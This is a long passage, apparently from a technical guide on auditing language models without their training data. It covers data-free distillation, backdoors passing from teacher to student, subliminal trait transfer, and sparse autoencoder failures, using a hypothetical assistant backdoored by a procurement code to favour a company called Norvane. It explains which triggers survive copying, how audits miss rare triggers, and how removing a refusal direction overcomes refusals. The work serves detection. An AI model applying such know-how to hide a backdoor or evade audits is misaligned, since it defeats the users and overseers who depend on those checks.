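An auditor may also overlook a single hit, because one question about a Harry Potter book looks like any other sample. Grouping similar samples helps only if there are several of them. At a rate of 1 in 512, an auditor needs about 8,000 samples for a 95% chance of getting at least ten related ones.

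A behaviour learned in pretraining can take many more samples to find. Suppose someone planted 500 poisoned documents among a billion, and the model reproduces them at the same rate, 1 in 2 million. The auditor would need about 6 million samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Nobody can read that many, so the auditor would need a program to select the suspicious ones. If it wrongly selected one harmless sample in 1,000, the auditor would have to read about 6,000 false alarms along with, on average, three real hits.

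## Copying the model without its data

An auditor can use a model's output to train a second model that behaves like the first. This is knowledge distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean popularised in 2015. The second model, called the student, learns to match the output probabilities of the first, called the teacher. Companies use distillation to get smaller and cheaper models, and an auditor could use it to get a model that is easier to study.

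For one input, the usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ tᵢ ln(tᵢ / sᵢ)

where tᵢ and sᵢ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to class i. Suppose the teacher gives a picture 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", while the student gives it 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.25, or about 0.23. It is zero only when the two networks agree, so training changes the student's weights to lower the average over many inputs.

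Distillation needs no labels, but it needs inputs, which normally come from the teacher's training data. Noise is the simplest substitute. *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that a student trained on pure noise reached 88% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, compared with 98.9% for the teacher. Noise works less well when the teacher was trained on photographs. *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching* (Micaelli and Storkey, 2019) found that networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, put most noise images in the same class. A student can therefore learn little from the teacher's outputs on noise.

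### Early ways to make the inputs

*Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Deep Neural Networks* (Lopes, Fenu and Starner, 2017) proposed that developers release a summary of the network's activations on the training data, such as their means and covariances at each layer. Anyone could then adjust noise images until their activations matched the summary. Student networks trained on these images recognised 69% to 92% of MNIST digits, depending on the kind of summary. The method still needed the developer's help, and few developers publish such summaries.

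Micaelli and Storkey needed only the teacher. They trained a generator to turn random numbers into images for which the teacher's and student's outputs differ. In each round, the generator takes one step to increase the divergence, then the student takes ten to reduce it. The generator's score is 0.23 for the picture in the example above and zero for a picture on which both networks give "cat" 0.9. A small student reached 83.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.0% for the same network trained on all the real images and 94.7% for the teacher. Most of the generated images were fine patterns that mean little to a person.

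Chen and colleagues' method, DAFL, also trains a generator but does not use the student to score it. The generator scores well if the teacher confidently assigns each image to one class, if the images strongly activate the teacher's last layer of features, and if all classes come up about equally often. Students reached 98.2% accuracy on MNIST and 92.2% on CIFAR-10. Training on real digits from another collection gave a lower accuracy on MNIST, 94.6%.

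### What batch normalisation stores

Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, noticed that the batch-normalisation layers of many image classifiers already contain the kind of summary that Lopes and his co-authors wanted developers to publish. During training, each of these layers rescales its activations using the mean and variance of each channel over the current batch of images. It also keeps running averages of both numbers, because the finished network may have to process one image at a time. These averages summarise the training data and remain in the model file after the developer has deleted the images.

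Yin and colleagues' method, DeepInversion, starts from noise and adjusts a batch of images by gradient ascent, much as feature visualisation does. It adds a penalty for every layer whose means and variances differ from the stored ones. For example, a layer might have a single channel with a stored mean of 0.5 and a stored variance of 0.04. If the synthetic images produce a mean of 2.0 and a variance of 1.0, the penalty is 1.5 + 0.96 = 2.46.

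This penalty greatly improved the student's accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the teacher scored 95.4%. Images optimised only for their class produced a student with 13.6% accuracy, hardly better than guessing. Penalties for unnatural pixels raised this to 30.0%, and adding the penalty based on stored statistics raised it to 91.4%. Favouring images on which the student and teacher disagreed brought it to 93.3%.

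On ImageNet, a new ResNet-50 trained for 250 passes over 140,000 synthetic images reached 73.8% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for the teacher. With 90 passes the student reached 68.0%, while 127,000 real photographs from COCO, a different public collection, gave 72.3%. An auditor who only wants a good copy may therefore do better with public photographs.

The stored statistics can also help the auditor judge which activations are normal. In the example above, the standard deviation is 0.2, so the auditor can tell without any photographs that an activation of 4 is more than 17 standard deviations above the mean. However, the statistics are poor evidence about rare examples. If one training image in 1,000 contains a trigger that raises a channel by 10, the stored mean rises by 0.01 and the variance by about 0.1, but the auditor doesn't know what either would have been without the trigger.

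### Copying current models

Most recent methods for image classifiers still train a generator, according to *Conditional Pseudo-Supervised Contrast for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025). *ZOPGA-KD* (2026) describes a method that trains no generator and uses only the teacher's output scores, so it works without access to the weights. Batch-normalisation matching has become less widely applicable because transformers, which underlie practically all current language models and many image models, usually normalise each token separately and store no averages over the training data. A developer can also obstruct copying. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (2025) deals with teachers that keep the search on inputs unlike the training data.

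Language models can generate their own inputs, so the auditor can sample text from the teacher and fine-tune a student on it, as Barbero and colleagues did with OLMo 2. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text instead, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every next token. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes this method as increasingly common in post-training. Tang, Anand and Paulo started each text with the first 64 tokens of a public document and measured the divergence in the opposite direction, with the student's probabilities as the weights. In the cat and dog example, the divergence in this direction is 0.31 instead of 0.23.

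The auditor ends up with a smaller model and a set of inputs, but no explanation of either. Micaelli and Storkey's student had 0.2 million weights to the teacher's 2.2 million, but even 0.2 million is far too many to read. A student that matches the teacher's outputs may compute them differently, so a direction in the student may have no counterpart in the teacher. The inputs are probably more useful, because the auditor can feed them to the teacher and record its activations. DeepInversion's images also give some hints of what a classifier relies on. Yin and colleagues observed that the images kept details such as bears' heads but reduced backgrounds to plain green or blue.

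### When a backdoor passes to the copy

A student may inherit its teacher's backdoor. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, trained ten teachers on CIFAR-10, each with a different kind of backdoor. They copied each teacher with Micaelli and Storkey's method and, for comparison, with clean real images. The table gives the attack success rate, which is how often a network assigns test images containing the trigger to the attacker's chosen class.

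| Trigger | Teacher | Student copied without data | Student copied with clean real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid in a corner | 99.9% | 96.9% | 4.3% |
| Small square, 3 × 3 | 98.7% | 96.8% | 1.7% |
| Watermark | 100% | 93.9% | 11.1% |
| Second picture blended in | 99.7% | 74.4% | 4.3% |
| Larger square, 8 × 8 | 99.6% | 57.2% | 17.8% |
| Square in a corner | 97.8% | 37.8% | 9.1% |
| Trigger on correctly labelled images | 94.3% | 17.5% | 2.1% |
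| Invisible change to a few pixels | 99.6% | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| Invisible change across the picture | 100% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Wave pattern across the picture | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Three of the ten backdoors passed to the data-free student with a success rate above 90%. Across the three data-free methods Hong and colleagues tried, that number ranged from three to eight.

The generator's search for images on which the teacher and student disagree helps explain this. The student starts without a backdoor, so if the generator adds something like the trigger to a picture of a dog, the teacher switches to the attacker's class and the student doesn't. The student then learns to switch as well.

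But a backdoor can pass to the student without such a search. One of the other methods uses only patches cut from a single large photograph. In its students, the backdoor had success rates of 99.6% with the grid and 100% with the watermark. Nobody had put a trigger in the photograph, so the teacher's outputs on the patches must have been enough to pass on the backdoor. Hong and colleagues suggest that some patches happened to resemble the watermark, which looks a little like random noise.

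Triggers that spread over the whole picture mostly failed to transfer, and transfer also depended on the teacher's size. When Hong and colleagues replaced the 16-layer teacher with a 40-layer one, the grid trigger's success rate on the student fell from 96.9% to 4.6%, even though the new student was more accurate on ordinary pictures.

A clean student therefore does not show that the teacher is clean. The wave pattern worked on 97.3% of pictures in the teacher and on none in the student. Copying with clean real images is even more misleading, since the backdoor success rate did not exceed 18% in any student. An auditor who copies a suspect classifier with public photographs and tests only the copy may miss a backdoor that was lost in copying. A backdoor in the student is better evidence that the teacher has one, provided the auditor can rule out weaknesses that clean classifiers also have.

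The synthetic images may also be worth checking. Hong and colleagues shuffled the channels in the teacher's last few layers, which usually changes the predicted class of a clean picture. A picture with a trigger often keeps its predicted class, because the trigger relies on so few channels. Some of the synthetic images also kept theirs, so an auditor could look for a pattern those images have in common.

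### Learning a trait from unrelated numbers

A student model can also pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In 2025, Cloud and co-authors instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on those numbers, and it came to prefer owls too. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also works with code and written-out reasoning. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites evidence that misaligned behaviour can spread the same way.

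Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed the original procedure closely:

1. Give the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction, that it loves wolves.
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. Discard every answer that contains anything else, until 10,000 answers remain.
3. Fine-tune the original model on these answers, without the instruction about wolves.
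4. Ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

With the best settings for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. It reached 97.9% when the system prompt in both training and testing told the student that it was ChatGPT. The effect largely disappeared when the training and testing prompts differed.

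Cloud and co-authors also ran an experiment on digit recognition. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated it 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits with the first ten. Nobody trains the spare outputs, but they change because they depend on the same inner layers. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and learns only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of noise. It never sees a digit or a label during training, yet it recognised 55% of real digits on average, where guessing would give 10%.

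### Why a shared starting point helps

Suppose training moved the teacher's two weights by Δ = (2, 1) from the shared starting point. For some noise image, let the gradient of a spare output be g = (1, −1). The teacher's output is then higher than the student's by about g · Δ = 1. To narrow the gap, the student takes a small step along g, say (0.1, −0.1). The dot product of this step with Δ is 0.1, so the student has moved slightly in the direction the teacher moved when it learned to recognise digits.

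This works for any gradient because the step is proportional to (g · Δ)g, so its dot product with Δ is proportional to (g · Δ)², which can't be negative. The guarantee doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights, because its gradients are different. If its gradient for the same image were (−1, 1), closing the same gap would move it by (−0.1, 0.1), away from the teacher.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a fuller version of this argument for a teacher that has taken a single training step. The analysis also suggests that noise works better than real pictures here because it excites all the dimensions of the inner layers, while real pictures excite only some.

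Real training takes many steps, so Kitkana and Arora measured the student's gradient throughout training. It pointed towards better digit recognition in 78% of steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. They then removed this small component from each step, using the same subtraction that removes a feature from an activation. The student matched the spare outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%, so the removed component had evidently caused it to learn to recognise digits.

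### Why nobody can read the trait in the data

In a language model, the instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations by roughly the same vector on every prompt, including prompts about numbers. Suppose this shift makes the teacher start 12% of its numbers with a 7 instead of 10%. Among 100 numbers, that means about 12 instead of 10, which could easily be chance. Among 10,000, it means about 1,200 instead of 1,000, a difference of more than six standard deviations. Consistent with this, *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) observes that demonstrations usually use tens of thousands of examples.

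Fine-tuning adds up many such small differences. A student with the same original weights can reproduce them by shifting its activations along the same vector, which also changes its answers about animals. A careful reader could notice the extra 7s by comparing the numbers with the original model's. But nothing in the numbers refers to owls, because the connection between owls and 7s exists only in the weights.

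Blank and colleagues tested this explanation on several traits. The teacher's numbers no longer passed on the trait when they removed the vector from its activations but kept the instruction, and did pass it on when they added the vector without the instruction. The trait did not transfer for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and for these animals, adding the vector directly to the original model had no effect either.

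Tang and colleagues tested how much of the signal is in the frequencies of the teacher's numbers alone. They replaced the numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. The random numbers still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Earlier experiments on larger chat models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the signal seems to take different forms in different models.

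### How strict are the conditions?

Researchers first thought that subliminal learning required the teacher and student to start with the same weights. Tang and colleagues found exceptions by training many pairs of models on numbers. They counted a run as a success if the student preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs, in percentage points |
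|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary in language models, but the effect is usually much weaker without it. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after the students had trained for so long that they had become worse at predicting ordinary text.

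Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on. Tang and colleagues found the effect when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model. *Subliminal Steering* also cites work in which the effect appeared with LoRA add-ons of every size once the researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data. The effect seems real but sensitive to the set-up.

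On-policy distillation passes on traits more readily. Tang and colleagues screened the training texts for words related to bears, but a preference for bears still transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. A few hundred texts, used repeatedly, gave about 90% of the effect of 20,000. This transfer is partly easier to explain than transfer through numbers, because the student is also trained on the teacher's probability of writing "bear" at each point. Removing animal names from the loss reduced the transfer sharply but did not always eliminate it.

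An auditor can't clear a student by reading the data it learned from, even if that data contains only numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an attempt to put such effects into words. A later section covers tests that compare activations, including one on a student that learned to love cats from such data. The assistant's own base model is the sensible student for an auditor who wants to copy the assistant that favours Norvane, because a student with other starting weights is more likely to lose the preference. Even then, a copy with no preference for Norvane would prove little, because some traits, like the love of raccoons, don't transfer.

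## Learning a dictionary of features from substitute activations

A copy of a model is no easier to interpret than the original, so an auditor needs a simpler description of what happens inside. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides one by learning a dictionary of directions, which the auditor can try to name one at a time. It learns them from activations, usually hundreds of millions, which an auditor without the training data has to get from another source.

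### How a sparse autoencoder works

A network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions if the features' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. An SAE is trained to separate the overlapping directions, on the assumption that only a few features are present at a time.

The SAE has two parts. The encoder gives every dictionary entry a score for how strongly it is present, and replaces negative scores with zero. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its score and adds up the results. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard loss as

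L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

where x is the activation, x̂ is the decoder's reconstruction of it, and zⱼ is the score of entry j. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises high scores, and λ sets its weight. Many recent SAEs drop the penalty and simply keep the k highest scores, a design called TopK.

Suppose a dictionary has the entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The SAE can reconstruct the activation exactly by scoring the first entry 3 and the second 4, or by scoring the third 5 and the others 0. With λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours using the third entry alone. Real dictionaries are much larger. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 entries for Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, and used between 80 and 320 entries per token.

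The usual measure of success is explained variance, which is 1 when the reconstruction is perfect and 0 when it is no better than always guessing the average activation. Neither a high explained variance nor a low loss shows that a dictionary entry matches a feature the model uses.

### Where the activations can come from

The auditor can have the model write text, as in the earlier section on sampling, and record its activations on that text. These activations contain whatever features the model uses in its own writing.

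Another option is to feed the model random tokens from its vocabulary. This is quick and covers every token, and the activations still depend on the model's weights. But a feature that needs several words in a sensible order, such as one for sarcastic remarks or polite refusals, will almost never be active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced every token's embedding with fresh noise in the input to a trained Pythia model. An SAE trained on the resulting activations often reconstructed them much less well than one trained on activations from ordinary text. Descriptions of its entries predicted when those entries would fire only about as well as chance. Heap and colleagues expected this because the same word had a different embedding each time.

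The auditor can also generate vectors from a formula, without using the model. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) choose thousands of random directions, decide for each sample which ones are present and how strongly, and add them up. Because these vectors don't depend on the audited model, an auditor would get the same dictionary for a harmless model as for a backdoored one. Matching some of the model's statistics hardly helps. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their vectors an average length of 28 to match one layer of Pythia-160M, but this doesn't show which directions Pythia uses.

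Such vectors are informative about a model only when its later layers process them, because the response then depends on the model's weights. The next section covers tests of image classifiers that use this approach. For dictionaries, the formula is useful because researchers know every true direction and can check how many of them an SAE finds.

### Dictionaries from the model's own text

In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs only on text that the models had generated themselves. They sampled roughly 100 million tokens from each model, prompting it with only the start token. For comparison, they trained SAEs with the same settings on the Pile and on FineWeb, another public collection of web text. They reasoned that web text may include material a model never learned to handle, and that an SAE may waste dictionary entries on the model's erratic response to it.

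They used random token sequences to look for such entries. If an entry fired on more than 10% of this gibberish, they called it a "fake feature", since an entry for a specific property should rarely respond to it. In five of seven models, the share of fake features was lower with the model's own text than with web text. The exceptions were the Pythia models, whose training data, the Pile, was close to the web text. Cho and colleagues did not check whether the remaining entries had clear meanings, so a low share of fake features is only weak evidence of a good dictionary.

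Cho and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the SAEs' output, for tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The SAEs trained on the model's own text did best in 12 of 18 comparisons.

The results for stability were less favourable. Two SAEs that start from different random weights should find the same features if those features are really there. Cho and colleagues paired the entries of two such SAEs and counted the pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table shows the share of entries with a match and the share of the vocabulary that ever appeared as the first token of the model's own text.

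| Model | Vocabulary seen as first token | Matched entries, own text | Matched entries, the Pile | Matched entries, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 21.5% | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.3% | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 0.40% | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.2% | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3% | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

In four of the five models, training the SAE on the model's own text produced less stable dictionaries than training it on either web collection, but the differences were small compared with the overall instability. In Llama 3.1 8B, about nine in ten entries had no counterpart in the second dictionary, whichever text the SAE was trained on. An auditor who finds a suspicious entry should therefore train a second SAE and check whether the entry reappears.

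An entry without a counterpart isn't necessarily meaningless. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes experiments in which the entries that reappeared carried most of the useful signal. The others had little individual effect, but together they covered groups of dimensions that did reappear. Stability also varies a lot with the set-up. In another experiment in the survey, 94% of the 3,072 entries in one dictionary had a close counterpart in a second.

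The model's own text did better than text that didn't suit it. Pythia 2.8B has not been trained to follow instructions. With its own text, 29% of entries matched, compared with 22% for two collections of instructions and 13% for a third. Text written by the smaller Pythia 1.4B gave 23%.

Cho and colleagues suspect that the openings of the generated text varied too little. Gemma 2B has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, but only about 1,000 appeared at the start of a sample, although 93% appeared somewhere. They suggest sampling the first token uniformly from the whole vocabulary or raising the temperature. They did not test instruction-tuned models, for which the chat template would probably be a better opening.

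### The text decides what the dictionary contains

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether an SAE would find a feature they already knew was in the model. Earlier research had found that chat models have a refusal direction, the average difference between the activations for harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction makes the model answer requests it would normally refuse.

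The researchers trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. Each had 32,768 entries and was trained on 400 million tokens, one from the Pile and the other from LmSys-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They put the Pile passages into the chat template as well, so the two datasets differed more in content than in format.

On conversations, the SAE trained on chats explained 81% of the variance, and the one trained on the Pile explained 75%. The dictionaries differed much more in how they represented refusal. A single entry from the chat dictionary approximated the refusal direction about as well as 32 entries from the Pile dictionary. The chat dictionary's most important entries for refusal fired at the end of harmful requests, while one of the Pile dictionary's top three fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

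Kissane and colleagues then removed single dictionary entries from the model's activations while it processed 100 harmful requests. Removing the chat dictionary's best entry overcame refusals more often than removing the Pile dictionary's best entry, and slightly more often than removing the refusal direction.

The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chats reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. This is probably because the Pile contains plenty of text about harmful things but few requests for help with them, so an entry for such requests would hardly improve the reconstruction. The study covers one small model and one SAE per collection of text, but other researchers have reported similar effects. In one case, adding text about biological weapons produced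 more entries on that subject.

This is encouraging for an auditor who knows which subject to investigate, because public text on that subject can replace the training data. But an auditor with no particular suspicion would have had no reason to prefer the chat dictionary, and would have seen little in the explained variance to suggest a problem with the other one.

### Two small examples

Suppose a model's activations have three numbers, each representing one feature: French text, computer code and the procurement code that makes the assistant favour Norvane. If the auditor's sample contains no procurement code, the third number is always zero. Any dictionary entry that adds to the third number makes the reconstruction worse, so training pushes the third number of every active entry towards zero. When a user later types the procurement code, the activation might be (2, 0, 3), which the SAE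 reconstructs as (2, 0, 0). The trigger appears only as reconstruction error, which the auditor can see only by running the model on the trigger.

The dictionary may also miss a feature that appears only rarely in the sample. Suppose the third feature has strength 3 and is active on one token in a million, or 100 times in a sample of 100 million. An entry for it would lower the average squared error by 9/1,000,000. An entry for a feature of strength 1 that is active on one token in a thousand would lower it by 1/1,000, about 110 times as much. A dictionary of limited size will therefore use its entries for more common features first.

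In the second example, activations have two numbers, the first for a mention of Norvane and the second for a recommendation. If the model recommends Norvane whenever it mentions the company, and recommends nothing else, both features are always active together. If they are also equally strong, every activation is a multiple of (1, 1), such as (2, 2). Separate entries (1, 0) and (0, 1) need a total score of 4 to reconstruct (2, 2), while the single entry (0.71, 0.71) needs only 2.83. The SAE will therefore learn one entry for both features.

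A larger sample of the same kind would not help. The pair (0.9, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.7) also adds up to (1, 1), so the auditor can't tell from the activations which two directions the model uses, or even that there are two. The auditor needs inputs that activate one feature without the other, such as a critical article about Norvane or a recommendation for a rival. A person can easily write these, but only after suspecting that the two features have merged.

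A related fault occurs when one feature is active only alongside another. Suppose the first number now represents any cloud provider and the second represents Norvane. Text about a rival gives (2, 0), and text about Norvane gives (2, 2). The dictionary with the lowest sparsity penalty has one entry, (1, 0), for rivals and another, (0.71, 0.71), for Norvane. An auditor who read the passages that activate the first entry would call it "cloud providers" and might not notice that it never activates on text about Norvane.

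Shi and colleagues describe this fault, which researchers call absorption, in Gemma 2 2B. One entry fired on words that begin with S, but not on "short". A separate entry for "short" carried the information about its first letter, and removing that entry made the model much less confident about the letter.

### Good scores for random networks

A dictionary with tens of thousands of entries is too large to check by hand, so researchers use automated scores. A language model reads passages that activate an entry and describes what they have in common. It then uses the description to predict where the entry fires in other passages. A high score means the description is accurate.

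Heap and colleagues applied this test to Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. In the larger models, the SAEs from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. A random network has learned nothing, but it still responds similarly each time it receives the same word. An entry can therefore fire on the word "river" and be accurately described as "the word river", but that description only reflects the input text and shows nothing about what the model learned.

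The dictionaries did differ in a way the scores did not capture. In the trained models, entries from later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, as expected of more abstract features, whereas entries in the random copies were specific to one or a few tokens at every layer.

An auditor can run this comparison without training data, since it needs only a copy of the weights and a random number generator. Heap and colleagues recommend running it routinely. A dictionary entry is poor evidence that the audited model learned anything if the same kind of entry appears in the dictionary of a randomised copy.

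People can also find convincing patterns in random directions. In a 2021 experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, annotators read the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron of the language model BERT and looked for a common pattern. They found one for 80% of neurons, but also for 82% of random directions. They found one in only 14% of random sets of sentences, so the patterns were real. But the patterns reflected how similar sentences cluster together, and a neuron's apparent meaning could change with the collection of text the sentences were drawn from.

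### How many true features does an SAE find?

Korznikov and colleagues used activations generated from a formula to count the features that SAEs miss. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active in each sample. Some were active in about one sample in 16, others in only one in 316,000. The SAEs also had 3,200 entries, enough for one per feature.

All four SAE designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, while TopK found 43%. Nearly all the directions they found were among the most frequent, which account for most of the variance. The direction for a backdoor's trigger would normally be among the least frequent.

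In an easier version where every feature was equally frequent, TopK found 99.9% of the directions. BatchTopK, a popular alternative, found only three of 3,200, even though its explained variance was 0.67. An auditor who saw only the explained variance might well have trusted BatchTopK's dictionary.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, comparing normally trained ones with versions in which they held some parts at or near random values. The partly random versions did surprisingly well.

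| Measure | Normal SAE | Version held near random values |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automated descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with a single entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The strongest of these versions was only partly random, because its directions could move as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A direction could therefore have a random component of 0.8 and a learned component of 0.6, which leaves a lot of room for learning in 2,304 dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58, and the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Even so, a dictionary with mostly random directions should not score within a few hundredths of a normal one on a test meant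 to show that it has found real features.

Independent random directions are also simpler than a language model's features, which overlap in meaning and occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a more realistic test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features occur only when a broader one does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and feature frequencies follow a curve like that of word frequencies in a language. The recommended SAE deliberately has only 4,096 entries, enough to match at most a quarter of the features, because a real model probably has more features than any dictionary has entries.

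The best SAE reached an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting the features that its entries matched. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.97, so the activations contained the information, but the SAEs failed to separate it. The SAE design with the best reconstructions was among the worst at finding true features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the features in fewer dimensions, this design's reconstructions improved further, but its entries matched the features less well.

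In this test every feature is a straight direction by construction, so the shape of features can't fully explain why SAEs fail on language models. Defenders of SAEs sometimes argue that they fail because real features may not be straight directions.

### What defenders reply

Korznikov and colleagues write that their results count against current evaluation methods and are not a verdict on SAEs. Heap and colleagues also don't claim that SAEs fail to capture what trained models have learned. A test that gives similar scores to good and bad dictionaries is weak, but that doesn't show that any particular dictionary is bad.

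Stricter tests do distinguish normal SAEs from random baselines. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs trained on a model that had learned chess from lists of moves. Researchers could reconstruct the board from the SAE's entries with a score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.01 when the model was untrained. Simple classifiers trained on labelled positions reached 0.98, so the dictionary missed some of the model's information about the board, but it clearly contained information acquired in training. In another test, researchers tried to control GPT-2's behaviour on a grammatical task by editing only a few entries, and SAEs with fixed random directions did markedly worse than normal ones.

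SAEs have also helped people repair a model. In an experiment by Marks and co-authors, also covered in the survey, a classifier was supposed to identify people's professions but had learned to rely on gender. A person read the 67 dictionary entries that most influenced the classifier and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Removing 55 entries at random changed nothing. Research on SAEs continues, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them "a valuable tool" and presents a new variant.

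In each of these successes, the researchers knew which property they were looking for, such as a chess position or the influence of gender, and had data in which it was often present. When someone can name the property in advance, a classifier trained on labelled examples usually does better than an SAE. A dictionary appeals to an auditor mainly because it might suggest something nobody had thought of, which is harder to measure. A later section covers how SAEs have done in audits of models with planted behaviours.

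### Naming a direction without training examples

An auditor can interpret a dictionary entry by reading the passages that activate it most. Some tools translate the entry's direction into words more directly, but most of them depend on data of their own.

The simplest method is projection onto the vocabulary, often called the logit lens. A language model's last step takes the dot product of the final activation with a vector for every token, and the tokens with the highest dot products become the most likely next words. An auditor can use a dictionary entry in place of the activation. For example, if the vector for "cloud" is (0.5, 0.9) and the vector for "river" is (1, −0.5), the dictionary entry (0.6, 0.8) scores 1.02 for "cloud" and 0.20 for "river".

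This needs only the weights, but it shows which words the direction makes more likely, which may differ from the words that activate it. That could be useful for the assistant with the hidden preference, where the entry for the procurement code might point to the start of "Norvane" and reveal the backdoor's effect but not its trigger. The method works best close to the last layer, because later layers can change a direction from an early layer beyond recognition.

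A newer version, the Jacobian lens, accounts for those later layers. For each token, it measures how much a small change in the activation would alter the model's chance of writing that token now or later, and averages this over many passages. It therefore needs a collection of text, but that text doesn't have to be the training data.

Shi and colleagues describe a test in which researchers split a concept's vector into a part that the Jacobian lens captures and a remainder. The captured part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for the same part of another concept's vector put that other concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. This is another reason for caution about explained variance, since a dictionary could reproduce more than 90% of the variance in such a vector and still miss the part with most of the effect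 on the model's answers.

Patchscope (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) uses the audited model to interpret its own directions. The auditor writes a prompt that sets up a simple pattern, such as repeating each word in a list, and replaces the activation at the last word with the direction to be interpreted. The model then continues the pattern, ideally with a word for whatever the direction represents. This requires no training, but the auditor has to choose how strongly to insert the direction. The method also relies on the output of a model that may have been built to mislead.

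### Training a model to read activations

An activation oracle is a copy of the audited model with a small trained add-on. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an auditor placing activations in the oracle's prompt and asking a question about them in ordinary language. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that Karvonen and co-authors trained such a model on questions whose answers they knew from the text behind the activations. This gives reliable training data for questions such as which language a passage is in, but none for questions about a hidden behaviour, because nobody knows those answers in advance, so the auditor has to hope that the oracle's skill carries over to them.

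In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of the model together. One, the verbaliser, writes a short description of an activation. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation. One way to write the loss is

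L = 1 − cos(h, ĥ)

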